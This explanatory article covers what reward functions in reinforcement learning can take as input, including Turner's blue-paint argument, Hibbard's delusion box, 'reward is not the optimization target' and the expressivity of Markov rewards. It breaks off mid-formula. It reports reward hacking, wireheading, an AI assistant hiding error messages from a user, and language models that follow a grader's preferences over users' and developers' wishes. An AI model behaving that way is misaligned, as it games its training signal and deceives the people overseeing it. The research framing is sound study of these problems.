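# Reward over observation histories versus single observations in reinforcement learning

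## What can a reward function grade?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by acting in its environment, which is everything outside the agent. The agent receives a number, called the reward, that rates how things went, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher rewards later. A reward function is the rule that produces the reward. Engineers write some reward functions by hand and train others on human judgements. In both cases, someone has to decide whether the function takes as input the current image from the agent's camera, the whole record of an evening's work, or the agent's general way of behaving. That decision limits which goals the reward can express and affects how much experience the agent needs before it learns anything from the reward.

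### The loop and its parts

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates several kinds of accident with a fictional robot that cleans up messes in an office. We can introduce the vocabulary using a version of that robot with one forward-facing camera.

At each step t, the robot receives one camera image, the observation oₜ, and takes an action aₜ, such as driving forward, turning or lowering the brush. The action changes the office, the camera takes a new image, and the reward function outputs a number rₜ. The state sₜ is the full condition of the office at that step, most of which the image doesn't show. It includes the robot's position, every stain on every floor and the crumbs under the sofa.

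Under partial observability, different states can produce the same observation. An image of bare carpet could come from a clean office or from one with a coffee spill just behind the robot. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, Murphy (2025) gives the example of an image of a door, which could come from many different locations, each of which may require a different action. Textbooks often start with the simpler Markov decision process (MDP), in which the observation reveals the whole state. When part of the state is hidden, as it always is for a robot in a real office, the problem is a partially observable MDP (POMDP).

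The history hₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) is the record of all observations and actions up to step t. Many papers say "trajectory" instead, but they define it differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses the word for a sequence of observations and actions, while *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses it for a sequence of states and actions. The difference doesn't matter in an MDP, where the agent observes the state. It matters for the robot because the sequence of states includes the spill behind its back, and the sequence of images may not.

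A policy π is the robot's rule for choosing actions, either from the latest image, π(o), or from the history, π(h). The return G is the sum of the rewards over a history, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards: G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, and a single reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent gets a slightly higher return by reaching the reward sooner.

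One policy can produce many histories, because people spill coffee at different times and in different places. The usual score for a policy is therefore its average return, J(π) = E[G]. When nothing is random, the average is a sum of rewards. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes a household robot that earns 1 for cleaning the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen. A policy of cleaning the attic and the kitchen has J = 4.

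### Six things a reward can take as input

In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues mention three possible inputs for a reward function: the current observation and action, the preceding four observations, and the whole sequence of observations. The table lists these and others from the wider literature, each with a reward that an office manager might want for the robot.

| What the reward grades | Notation | A possible reward for the robot |
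|---|---|---|
| One observation | R(o) | Minus one for each mess visible in the current image |
| An observation and an action | R(o, a) | The same, with a deduction for running the brush at full power |
| The last n observations | R(oₜ₋ₙ₊₁, …, oₜ) | A bonus when a stain shrinks over four successive images |
| The true state, usually with the action | R(s, a) | Minus one for each mess in the office, in view or not |
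| The whole history | R(h) | A bonus at the end of the evening if the robot swept each room before mopping it |
| The policy | J(π), or a score that is not an average | The most cleaning on average, provided that breakages average less than one a month |

A reward on a single observation, R(o), depends only on the current image. Murphy describes a way to build one without writing rules about messes. One neural network turns the image into a list of numbers, another does the same for a sentence that states the goal, and the reward is the similarity between the two lists. With the sentence "a clean kitchen floor", the robot would earn more reward the better its current image matched those words. *What You See Isn’t Always What You Want*, a 2019 blog post, argues that rewards on single observations may be unable to produce the behaviour that designers want.

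Adding the action gives R(o, a), which can grade effort and roughness even when the observation doesn't show them. The simulated robotics tasks in OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of test environments, deduct reward for large torques, the turning forces that the agent applies at the robot's joints. R(o) and R(o, a) are both Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) formally define reward as R(o, a) when they examine the claim that all goals amount to maximising a sum of rewards.

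A reward function that sees the last n observations can grade recent change, such as whether a stain is shrinking or which way a ball is moving. Four images were enough for the Atari games that Christiano and colleagues used. Longer windows suit events that unfold slowly. Murphy's example is MineCLIP, a learned reward for Minecraft that scores the last K frames against a goal in plain language, such as shearing a sheep to obtain wool. It can be hard to tell from a single frame whether that has happened. Events before the window do not affect the reward.

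The true state includes things that no camera image shows, such as the spill behind the robot. A simulator can compute R(s, a) because it has the state in memory. In a real office nobody has access to the full state, so the state reward serves mainly as a theoretical standard. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) use it this way in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They define the true reward as R(s), a function of the state alone, and then study a human who has to judge from observations.

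The state describes the present completely but may omit the past, so the table's entries don't form a hierarchy in which each includes the one below. A mopped floor may be exactly the same whether or not the robot swept it first, so R(s, a) cannot reward sweeping before mopping unless the state happens to record the order. The designer can add such a record, though storing the full history makes the state much larger. Murphy points out that one can always expand the state to include the entire past sequence of states, after which a Markov reward on the enlarged state covers everything that a reward on state histories would.

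A history reward R(h) can depend on the order of events, how often they occurred, and what happened long ago. The return from a Markov reward also scores a whole history, by adding up the rewards from each step, but a history reward need not split into parts that each depend on one step. A designer can write such a goal in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, which *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares with several kinds of reward. For example, the statement "the agent reaches state A at some point" is true or false of the whole sequence. Abel and colleagues instead have the designer rank histories of a fixed length, and ask whether the returns from some reward function would rank them the same way.

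A history reward can be spread over the steps instead of arriving all at once at the end. Bowling and colleagues start from a utility u(h), one number for a whole history, and reward the agent at each step with the change in u. If the empty history has utility zero, these rewards add up to u(h). The robot would still receive a number at every step, but whoever computes it would need the record of the evening so far.

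The last row of the table is the policy, whose score can depend on every history the robot could produce and how likely each one is. Often this adds less than it seems to, because the ordinary J(π) is only an average of the scores of individual histories. A policy-level objective in the stricter sense need not be such an average. Bowling and colleagues discuss two examples. One maximises the expected sum of one reward while keeping the expected sum of another above a limit, and the other subtracts a penalty for variance in the return. The manager's condition on breakages has the first form. No single evening can satisfy or violate a limit on a monthly average, so the manager could not attach the penalty to any one history. Abel and colleagues describe a coarser version, in which the designer only specifies which policies are acceptable.

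### The grader, the reward input and the policy's memory

The table covers only the reward function's input, which is easy to confuse with what the grader looks at and what the policy can hold in memory.

The grader is the person or program whose judgement sets the reward. If a hand-written rule counts the messes in an image, that rule is the grader, so the grader's view and the reward input are the same. The two can differ when engineers train a reward model, as in training from human comparisons of short video clips. A reward model is a learned function that predicts human judgements and supplies the reward in the human's place. For example, the human may have watched a long recording, while the model receives only one image.

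The policy's memory is the information it can use to pick the next action. Murphy distinguishes policies that use only the current observation, policies that use the last few observations together (usually called frame stacking when the observations are images), and recurrent networks, which keep a running summary of the past.

Suppose the office manager grades the robot on its full history each evening, recorded by a ceiling camera. The robot trains on a reward model, R(o), that takes only its current image, while its policy receives the last four. On Monday the robot sweeps some crumbs into its bin. On Tuesday it sweeps them under the sofa, and the manager gives Tuesday a bad mark. Both evenings end with the same image of a bare floor, so the reward model must give that image the same reward both times. It could distinguish the two evenings only from the few images that show the sweeping.

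In the reverse case, the reward model takes the entire history, but the manager sees only one photograph at the end of each evening. Monday and Tuesday get the same mark because their photographs are the same. The marks contain no information about what the manager would have thought of crumbs under the sofa, and a longer input to the reward function cannot by itself make up for what the manager never saw.

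A policy can lack the memory it needs even when the manager sees everything and the reward function takes the whole history as input. Suppose the reward function rewards the robot for each room it cleans exactly once, and the robot comes to a corridor with two identical doors. If its policy has the form π(o), the robot can't tell which room it has already cleaned, and it will lose reward even though the reward function is sensible. Conversely, a policy with a long memory can train on a reward function that grades only the current image.

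In research papers, the person evaluating an agent may observe either less or more than the agent does. Christiano and colleagues removed OpenAI Gym's torque penalty because it depends on something a person watching a video cannot see directly. Lang and colleagues give the policy the full state and the human only observations. In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the user by redirecting them. Bowling and colleagues allow for a designer who observes more than the agent does, as a manager with a ceiling camera would.

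The graded record is ambiguous about what happened when it fits several different courses of events. For example, a photograph of a bare floor is consistent with the crumbs being in the bin or under the sofa.

Feedback leaves the reward function ambiguous when it fits several different reward functions. For example, a manager who has seen both evenings in full and prefers Monday may object to hidden crumbs, or may only dislike the robot bumping the sofa.

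## Why can a reward on single observations fail?

The office manager cannot tell from a photograph of a bare floor where the crumbs went. AI safety researcher Alex Turner built a much broader argument on this kind of ambiguity in his 2019 post *What You See Isn't Always What You Want*. He concluded that a designer may be unable to find any reward on the current camera image that makes a capable robot's best plan a good one. Turner later withdrew his endorsement of the post, though his reasons undercut only some of its claims.

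### An ideal judge of camera images

Turner starts by imagining a reward function better than any real designer has. For any image, it would output the rating that a moral and intelligent person would give after long thought.

Even this judge lacks the information to grade images well. A completely black image may mean that the lens cap is on, or that the power has failed in a burning building. An image of people dying may be real or faked in Photoshop. The judge has to give an image the same number whether the state behind it is fine or terrible. Turner contrasts this with grading whole histories of the universe, where the designer could assign 1 to every history that leads to a better world than the present one and 0 to the rest. These histories include everything that happens, which is far more than the robot's record of what it saw.

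Grading each image by how good the states behind it are on average can fail, because that average depends on what the robot does. Suppose 95 out of 100 blue images come from harmless states, so the judge gives blue a high mark. Once the robot finds an easy but undesirable way to produce blue images, most blue images will come from that, and the old average will be wrong.

Turner gives the example of a reward that rises with the number of blue pixels. It seems intended to make a robot look at blue objects, but a robot that can control what reaches its camera gets more reward by showing itself solid blue forever. In an environment where the robot can't do this, the same reward function might work as intended. The designer therefore can't tell whether a reward function is good just by reading it. Alignment, meaning that the agent does what its designers want, depends on the reward function and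 the environment together, so Turner writes that "alignment isn't a property of reward functions". The designer has to choose rewards so that the highest-scoring sequence of images the robot can get comes from good behaviour, which requires knowing how the world works and what the robot can do in it.

The argument assumes that the environment is partially observable, that the reward is Markov, and that the robot is farsighted and can compute the optimal policy, the one with the highest average return. It does not depend on wireheading, in which an agent takes control of the source of its own reward. In the comments on the post, a reader took the point to be that designers end up rewarding bad states. Turner answered that there may be no reward function whose optimal policy does good things. His extreme case was AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward but that no computer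 could run exactly. He claimed, without proof, that giving AIXI any weighted sum of the camera's colour values as its reward "leads to doom", unless the weights are all zero.

### Blue blocks and blue paint

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised the argument with an example. A designer wants an agent to collect all the blue blocks in a room, and rewards it for having blue in its observations. This might work well if the agent can only pick up and move blocks, but it works badly if the agent also has a paintbrush and blue paint, because it can then get the reward by painting things blue.

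In this example, each image is either B, with a patch of blue in the corner where the blocks should go, or N, without one. The camera is too crude to distinguish a pile of blue blocks from a blue wall. Gathering the blocks takes longer than painting the wall. The reward is R(N) = 0 and R(B) = r, with no discounting over the five steps.

| Plan | Images over five steps | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Gather the blocks | N, N, N, B, B | 2r |
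| Paint the corner | N, B, B, B, B | 4r |
| Do nothing | N, N, N, N, N | 0 |

If r is positive, painting is the best plan. If r is negative, doing nothing is best, and if r is zero, all three plans tie. So no value of r makes gathering the only best plan. Changing R(N) doesn't help either. If N is worth n and B is worth b, gathering returns 3n + 2b. This is halfway between the 5n from doing nothing and the n + 4b from painting, so it can't be larger than both. Discounting also doesn't help, because painting gives the robot every blue image that gathering does, plus two earlier ones.

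Turner thought that the argument also held for rewards on the last n observations, as long as n "isn't ridiculously large". The room example suggests he was probably right, although a reward on the last two images can make gathering the best of the three plans. Suppose the reward is 2 for a change from N to B, −1 for two blue images in a row and 0 for two without blue. Gathering then returns 1, painting −1 and doing nothing 0. But the designer tuned these numbers to three particular plans, and a robot that waits three steps before it paints sees N, N, N, N, B and earns 2, more than it would by gathering. The rewards also no longer sensibly measure how good an image is, which was Turner's complaint about rewards that have to steer behaviour instead of grading what the robot sees.

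He conceded that rich observations would probably ease the problem. If the camera is sharp enough to show brush strokes, the pile and the painted wall produce different images, so the designer can reward only the pile. He said the problem disappears in a fully observable environment, because a theorem for deterministic environments with finitely many states guarantees Markov rewards whose only optimal policy is desirable. The reward would then depend on the true positions of the blocks, and the robot would get no reward for painting the wall.

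The reward function could also take the action as an input. Suppose r = 1 and the designer deducts 3 whenever the robot takes the action "paint". Gathering still returns 2, painting returns 4 − 3 = 1, and doing nothing returns 0. For any positive r, gathering is the best of the three plans if the deduction is larger than 2r.

Deducting reward for painting is easy in a simulation with a button marked "paint". A physical robot usually outputs motor commands, such as a torque for each joint, which seldom come with such a label. The same swing of the arm spreads paint if the gripper holds a wet brush and pushes a block if it doesn't. Whether the swing counts as painting depends on the state, which the designer could not grade in the first place. If the brush is visible in the image, a reward on the image and the motor command together might identify painting, but the robot could then avoid the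 deduction by holding the brush out of view.

Turner exempted two training methods from his argument. The first is training from human preferences over trajectories, the method Christiano and colleagues used. The second is iterated amplification, a proposal in which an overseer judges the agent with help from copies of the current model. Turner explained briefly that iterated amplification bases its updates on policies, while Shah described it as letting the reward depend on the agent's internal cognition.

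A reward on trajectories can also fail if a trajectory consists only of images. A robot that waits two steps and then paints sees N, N, N, B, B, the same images as a robot that gathers the blocks. A reward on the full sequence of images must score the two plans equally, so it cannot make gathering the only best plan if the robot is free to wait. A reward on universe-histories would distinguish the plans, but people who compare recordings do not have universe-histories. Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, feedback from partial observations produces policies that look better than they are.

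### Grading the agent's model of the world

A commenter on Turner's post proposed defining the goal over a model of the world instead of over observations. The agent would learn the model and evaluate each action by the modelled world it leads to. The designer would have to build an accurate model and, separately, identify the good and bad states in it. The agent would then work out which actions and observations lead to the good states.

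This idea predates the post. In 2011 Daniel Dewey contrasted reinforcement learning agents with what he called observation-utility maximisers, which evaluate possible futures using their own utility function. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems for agents that are part of the world they act in, notes that attempts to stop an advanced reinforcement learning agent from wireheading keep failing, whereas Dewey's kind of agent does not have this problem. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) similarly contrasts reinforcement learning agents with agents whose utility depends on the state of the environment.

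In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) gives a small example in which the environment has three hidden variables, s, r and v, each either true or false. The agent normally observes s and v. At every step it guesses the value of r, which it never observes, and gets utility 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. It can also overwrite its own observations with any values it chooses, an option Hibbard calls a delusion box. An agent whose reward depended on its observations would use the box to show itself whatever gave the highest reward.

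Hibbard's agent leaves the box alone because its utility depends on predicting a variable in the environment, which requires accurate observations. That variable, r, always takes the value that another variable, s, had one step earlier, so an agent that keeps watching s can guess r correctly every time. The variable s follows a fixed rule with probability 0.99 and takes the opposite value otherwise. If the agent blinds itself, it can still predict r for a while, but the unseen deviations accumulate and its accuracy falls towards chance, with an expected utility of 0.5. Hibbard points out that the incentive to keep observations accurate disappears in a deterministic environment, where an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without observing it. He presents his results as examples, not as a proof for a broad class of agents.

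In the room with the blocks, such a robot would know that it had painted the corner, because its model draws on its actions as well as its images. It could therefore tell the delayed painter's N, N, N, B, B from the gatherer's. Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), explains that a utility based on a learned model must be a function of the entire history, because the agent infers the model from that history. Hibbard's remedy is thus a history reward that the agent computes for itself using a world model. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* formalises rewards that are not functions of the observation history. These are for agents, such as a donor in Dominica who gives money to fight malaria, that care about things they never perceive.

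The designer still has to specify which part of the model matters. The agent learns its model after the designer has written the utility function, so the function can only contain a description of that part, which the agent then matches against the model it learns. In Hibbard's example, the description is "the environment variable that is not observed". He acknowledges that such a description might match nothing in the learned model, or several things. He expects designers to know enough about the physical world to avoid this, and gives the example of a utility of 1 whenever John Smith is healthy.

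Turner was much more pessimistic. He doubted that locating the right concept in a model would be any easier than specifying the right objective, and said he knew of no fundamental progress towards building a system that maximises the number of diamonds in the physical universe. The learned representation would have to separate diamonds cleanly from everything else, because a strong optimiser would exploit any error at the boundary. The commenter thought that neural networks already learned many human concepts and that these could be refined, but he shared the worry about boundaries. Optimising an image until a classifier is certain about it often gives grotesque results, and he expected a careless diamond maximiser to fill the world with the diamond equivalent of those images. He hoped that classifiers that track their own uncertainty would help.

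Agents can also learn the utility function instead of having it specified by hand. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* calls manual specification the main drawback of utility agents, and proposes treating the reward signal as evidence about a true utility function that the agent doesn't know. This makes the agent rely on people again, which creates a new way to cheat. *Embedded Agency* warns that such an agent could have a motive to drug people if that made its job easier.

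### Does reward become the agent's goal?

Turner later marked his 2019 post "No longer endorsed" because he had come to think it wrongly treated reward functions as specifications of a goal. In his newer view, reward is a signal that changes the network during training, and the trained network need not have reward as its goal. He compared reward to a learning rate, which controls how much each piece of training data changes the network, except that reward sets the rate separately for each piece.

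*Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that training an agent with reward need not make it seek reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the success, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. If the robot later learns that the button exists, it has no obvious reason to seize it, because training has strengthened its habits around trash but never a plan to get the button pressed. A robot that cares about trash even has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it could change what the robot cares about.

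Turner also discusses convergence theorems, which give conditions under which a learning algorithm must reach an optimal policy. Those conditions can require far more exploration than is possible in practice, because a robot that tried every action, for example, would soon destroy itself.

The blue-block room illustrates how much of the 2019 argument this removes. Let r = 1, and suppose early in training the robot gathers in 50% of episodes, does nothing in 49% and paints in 1%. Its average return J is 0.5 × 2 + 0.01 × 4 = 1.04. Policy-gradient methods, the family that Turner's essay addresses, make a choice more likely when it returns more than average. The simplest version has one adjustable score per plan and uses a softmax function to turn the scores into probabilities. The average push on each score is then the plan's probability times the difference between its return and J. This is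 0.5 × (2 − 1.04) = 0.48 for gathering, 0.01 × (4 − 1.04), or about 0.03, for painting, and about −0.51 for doing nothing.

Training therefore pushes sixteen times harder towards gathering than towards painting, even though painting earns twice as much. If the engineers stop early, they will probably have a robot that gathers blocks. If the paint is on a shelf that the robot never reaches in training, the robot will gather blocks however long they train it. But if the paint stays within reach and training continues, the robot comes to gather blocks almost every time and J approaches 2. Painting is then the only plan with an above-average return, so each time the robot happens to paint, training makes it more likely to paint again.

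The core of the 2019 post still holds as a claim about optimal policies, although its author has disavowed it. A return of 4r exceeds 2r for any positive r, regardless of what the robot cares about, and whether painting is possible still depends on the environment. Images are also still ambiguous. These points apply directly to a system that searches for the plan with the highest return, as AIXI does by definition. The general claim that no reward on images could work in the real world is still a conjecture, as it was in 2019.

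A robot trained on a reward that favours painting can still learn to gather, so a designer does not necessarily need a reward function under which gathering is optimal. A reward function whose optimal policy is perfect also does not guarantee a good robot, because training may never reach that policy.

The robot could still paint without any interest in reward. It may simply have learned to make the corner blue. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for agents that reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward, so a robot that gets a high return by painting may not be one.

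Whether training produces reward optimisers is a separate dispute. In the comments under Turner's essay, Paul Christiano objected that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so training will tend to select for the former. He thought incomplete exploration would prevent this only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice. Steve Byrnes replied that the two may match in the first examples an agent meets, and that the agent may come to want to complete the task before it sees them differ. Lukas Finnveden found that less plausible for human feedback, where an AI can almost always do slightly better by working out what the human will rate highest. The blue-block robot is closer to Byrnes's case, because reward and gathering match until it finds the paint.

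The choice of algorithm matters too. In 2023, Turner added a note that his essay was about model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly without a learned model of the environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern considers reward to be the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner has since come to think it more likely that training produces reward optimisers, partly because language models have already learned about reward when reinforcement learning begins. Reasoning about reward can therefore be present from the start, and training can strengthen it.

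*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests language models for a similar problem, pursuing the grader's approval instead of the intended goal. Models with either aim behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore fine-tuned models on synthetic documents that changed their beliefs about what the grader rewards, so that those beliefs conflicted with what users or developers wanted. They then measured whose preferences the models followed. Intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, from a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities and without safety training, often followed the grader's preferences, and tended to do so more as the run progressed. In gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferences was 33% for the unmodified model and 86% for a version that the researchers had trained to exploit flaws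 in its rewards.

Following a grader's preferences is not the same as seizing the reward button, and models without safety training may differ from those that companies release. These results are compatible with Turner's narrower claim that reward does not become the goal by definition, but they count against his 2022 expectation that reward would remain a weak, secondary motive. For models like these, asking which behaviour would earn the most reward is a better way to predict what they will do than his essay suggested.

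## Which tasks need a reward over histories?

Turner conceded that his objection to rewards on single images would not apply to a robot that observes the full state at every step. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) describes a simple reward for this case. A designer who knows the right action in every state can assign a reward of +1 to that action and −1 to any other, which makes the right policy optimal.

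Even when a robot observes the full state, a reward that depends only on the latest state and action can fail to express what its designer wants. The designer may accept several different policies, or may care about what the robot did ten minutes ago. These failures bear on the reward hypothesis, which the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. The hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number that the agent receives. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it among the field's dogmas, but adds that it hardly deserves the name, because the hypothesis was meant to organise how people think about goals.

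### Three meanings of "task"

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* uses a thought experiment to examine the hypothesis for Markov rewards. Alice has a task in mind and writes a reward function for Bob, an agent that maximises its return. The environment has finitely many states. Alice may know everything about it, and Bob observes its state at every step. Her reward can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state.

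One could define Alice's task as a single best policy. That leaves a lot out, as a well-known grid world of four by three cells shows. One cell holds a goal and another holds a fire. Naming the quickest route to the goal doesn't tell us whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still. The paper therefore considers three richer definitions:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** The reward must give every acceptable policy the same value from the starting state, and every other policy a lower value.
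- **An ordering of policies.** Alice might rank a few policies as great, some as good and some as terrible, and leave the rest unranked.
- **An ordering of trajectories of a fixed length.** Alice might rank safely reaching the goal within thirty steps, or reaching a halfway point within twenty, above everything else.

The main negative result, Theorem 4.1, is that for each of these definitions there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward can express.

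Some of the failures are trivial. Alice might accept one policy and reject another that differs from it only in a room Bob never enters. Bob behaves identically under both, so they have the same value under any reward. Bowling and colleagues attribute this failure to the task, since their assumptions rule out preferring one policy to another that produces the same histories.

One of the 2021 paper's examples, always moving in the same direction on a grid, is partly of this kind. The four straight lines out from an interior starting cell pass through different cells, so if moves never fail, Alice can penalize Bob for leaving the line he started along. But no Markov reward can separate "always go left" from a policy that goes left along the leftward line but would turn right in cells it never reaches.

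### Sweep one room, mop the other

A more serious failure can occur with only two states and two actions. Each evening the office robot cleans the kitchen and then the hall. In each room it can sweep (action 1) or mop (action 2). The manager wants it to sweep one room and mop the other, and doesn't mind which.

Let k₁ and k₂ be the rewards for sweeping and mopping the kitchen, and h₁ and h₂ the rewards for sweeping and mopping the hall. There are four policies.

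| Policy | Kitchen | Hall | Value | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₁₁ | sweep | sweep | V₁₁ = k₁ + γh₁ | no |
| π₁₂ | sweep | mop | V₁₂ = k₁ + γh₂ | yes |
| π₂₁ | mop | sweep | V₂₁ = k₂ + γh₁ | yes |
| π₂₂ | mop | mop | V₂₂ = k₂ + γh₂ | no |

Adding the two acceptable values gives k₁ + k₂ + γ(h₁ + h₂). Adding the two unacceptable values gives the same total, so

V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂.

If both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right, so no choice of the four rewards works. If the manager makes the two acceptable policies tie for first place, the other two must tie with them. Since each policy here produces exactly one history, the same sum also rules out a Markov reward for the corresponding ordering of policies or of trajectories.

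The manager can still get a clean office with a reward that doesn't match the manager's preferences. With no discounting, a reward of 1 for sweeping the kitchen and 1 for mopping the hall gives π₁₂ a value of 2, so the robot will follow that acceptable policy. But π₂₁, which the manager likes just as much, gets 0, less than the 1 that each of the two unacceptable policies gets.

The misstatement starts to matter when the robot doesn't control the first step. Suppose a human cleaner does the kitchen, sweeping on some evenings and mopping on others, and the hall looks the same either way. The robot should do whichever task the cleaner didn't. A Markov reward on the hall favours sweeping every evening, mopping every evening, or neither, so it can't express this rule.

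A history reward solves the problem by giving 1 at the end of the evening if the two actions differed and 0 otherwise, so V₁₂ = V₂₁ = 1 and V₁₁ = V₂₂ = 0. Adding one bit of memory to the state also works. The designer splits "in the hall" into two states, "in the hall after a swept kitchen" and "in the hall after a mopped kitchen", and gives 1 for mopping in the first and for sweeping in the second. The reward is then Markov on the enlarged state. Reward machines, small automata that keep track of such facts, do this systematically. On the evenings with the human cleaner, the policy also needs the extra bit to tell which action will be rewarded.

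### A test for whether a Markov reward exists

Alice doesn't have to find a proof like this for every task. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards:

V(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) R(s, a)

Here ρ(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. The environment and the policy determine these weights, so only the rewards are unknown. Each requirement that Alice places on the values is then a linear equation or inequality in the rewards. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under such constraints, can find rewards that satisfy them all, if any exist.

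For a set of acceptable policies, the program requires every policy in the set to have the same value, and that value to exceed the value of policies outside the set by at least ε. It then maximizes ε. If the maximum is greater than zero, the program returns a reward function that expresses the task. Otherwise, no Markov reward expresses it. In the two-room case, the constraints require V₁₁ + ε and V₂₂ + ε to be at most V₁₂, which equals V₂₁. Adding them gives V₁₁ + V₂₂ + 2ε ≤ V₁₂ + V₂₁, and since V₁₁ + V₂₂ = V₁₂ + V₂₁, ε can't exceed zero.

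The program only needs to compare the acceptable policies with their neighbours, meaning the policies that differ from one of them in exactly one state. With four states and three actions, there are 81 deterministic policies, but each has only eight neighbours. Checking the neighbours is enough because a series of single-state improvements can turn any policy into an optimal one. A series that starts from an unacceptable policy has to pass through one of these neighbours to reach the acceptable set. If the acceptable policies all beat the neighbours, they also beat everything further away.

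The same reasoning explains the paper's separate proposition that no reward over single observations can express the two-room task, whatever the discount factor or the rule for moving between the rooms. The two acceptable policies differ in both rooms, so changing either policy in just one room gives an unacceptable policy. At least one of those changes would raise the value or leave it unchanged, but a reward that expressed the task would have to make every one of them lower the value.

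The test runs in polynomial time if Alice can use any real numbers as rewards. If she must choose from a fixed, finite list of values, one version of the problem becomes NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

To find out whether the two-room task is a rare case, the paper applied the test to 200 random sets of acceptable policies in each setting and counted how many a Markov reward could express. The standard environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and randomly chosen transitions, and the standard set contained two policies. The experiments varied each of these numbers, the randomness of the transitions and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks were inexpressible. The share that a reward could express fell as the set grew, and it fell sharply as the policies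 became less alike.

The experiment used random sets of policies as tasks, in tiny environments, and the paper warns that the trends may depend on the environments chosen. In real tasks, people tend to accept policies for a reason, such as that they all leave the floor clean, and such a reason may be easy to reward. The experiment shows that inexpressible tasks are common among all possible tasks, but not that they are common among the tasks people would set.

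Whether a task can be expressed also depends on how strict the definition is. In a looser version, acceptable policies may have different values as long as each one has a higher value than every unacceptable policy. Suppose the manager rejects only the evening when the robot mops both rooms. This task can't be expressed under the strict version, because making the other three policies tie forces π₂₂ to tie with them. Under the looser version, a reward of 1 for each swept room works, because it gives the acceptable policies values of 2, 1 and 1 and the unacceptable one 0. In the experiment, visibly more tasks could be expressed under the looser version. The original two-room task still can't be, because the proof for that task doesn't depend on the acceptable policies tying.

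A smaller experiment used a reward from the linear program to train an agent in the grid world with the fire, where each move has a 35% chance of slipping sideways. The researchers chose two extremely cautious policies, in which an agent next to the fire moves at right angles to the way it needs to go until a slip carries it forward. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, quickly found one of these policies with the designed reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned more slowly and settled on slightly different behaviour.

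### One task in two offices

The test applies to one environment at a time. A task can be expressible in each of several environments and still have no single reward that works in all of them (Theorem 4.7).

The proof uses two environments with the same states and actions, which we can picture as two offices. In both, a lift delivers the robot at random to the kitchen or the hall, and the robot can press one of two buttons. In the first office, button 1 keeps the robot where it is and button 2 takes it to the other room. In the second office, the buttons' effects are swapped. The task is to press button 1 in the kitchen and button 2 in the hall.

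In the first office, a robot that does this always ends up in the kitchen and stays there, so a reward of 1 for the kitchen and −1 for the hall expresses the task. In the second office, the same button presses take it to the hall, so the rewards must be reversed. A single reward function can't express the task in both offices, because it would have to reward each room more than the other.

This resembles the blue-block room, where the usefulness of a reward on blue depended on the paint in the environment. But the proof covers only rewards on the state. A reward on both state and action can be positive for pressing button 1 in the kitchen and button 2 in the hall, which works in both offices. The paper conjectures, without proving it, that similar cases exist for rewards that include actions. It also shows that a designer who can list the possible environments in advance can put all the constraints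 into one linear program, which finds a shared reward if one exists.

A weakness of rewarding named actions is that the designer must already know the right action in every state. If the wiring had changed the right action, the agent would still have been rewarded for the old one. Bowling and colleagues raise a related objection to defining goals as behaviour. An agent with such a goal only has to carry out the policy that defines it, and doesn't have to work out how to achieve anything.

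### Goals as preferences over histories

Bowling and colleagues start instead from preferences over histories of observations and actions. Because most environments involve chance, they consider preferences over gambles, such as a 50% chance of one history and a 50% chance of another. They then ask what conditions these preferences must meet for a reward function to represent them.

Four of the conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classical theory of rational choice:

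- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, the manager prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if the manager ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.
- **Independence:** mixing both options with the same third one doesn't change the ranking. A manager who prefers a swept floor to a mopped one also prefers "heads swept, tails untouched" to "heads mopped, tails untouched".
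- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

When preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function u that gives each history a number, and the manager always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. The history reward from the first section, which pays the change in utility at each step, is then always available. If h is the history so far and t is the next transition, meaning one observation and the action that follows it, the reward is

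r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

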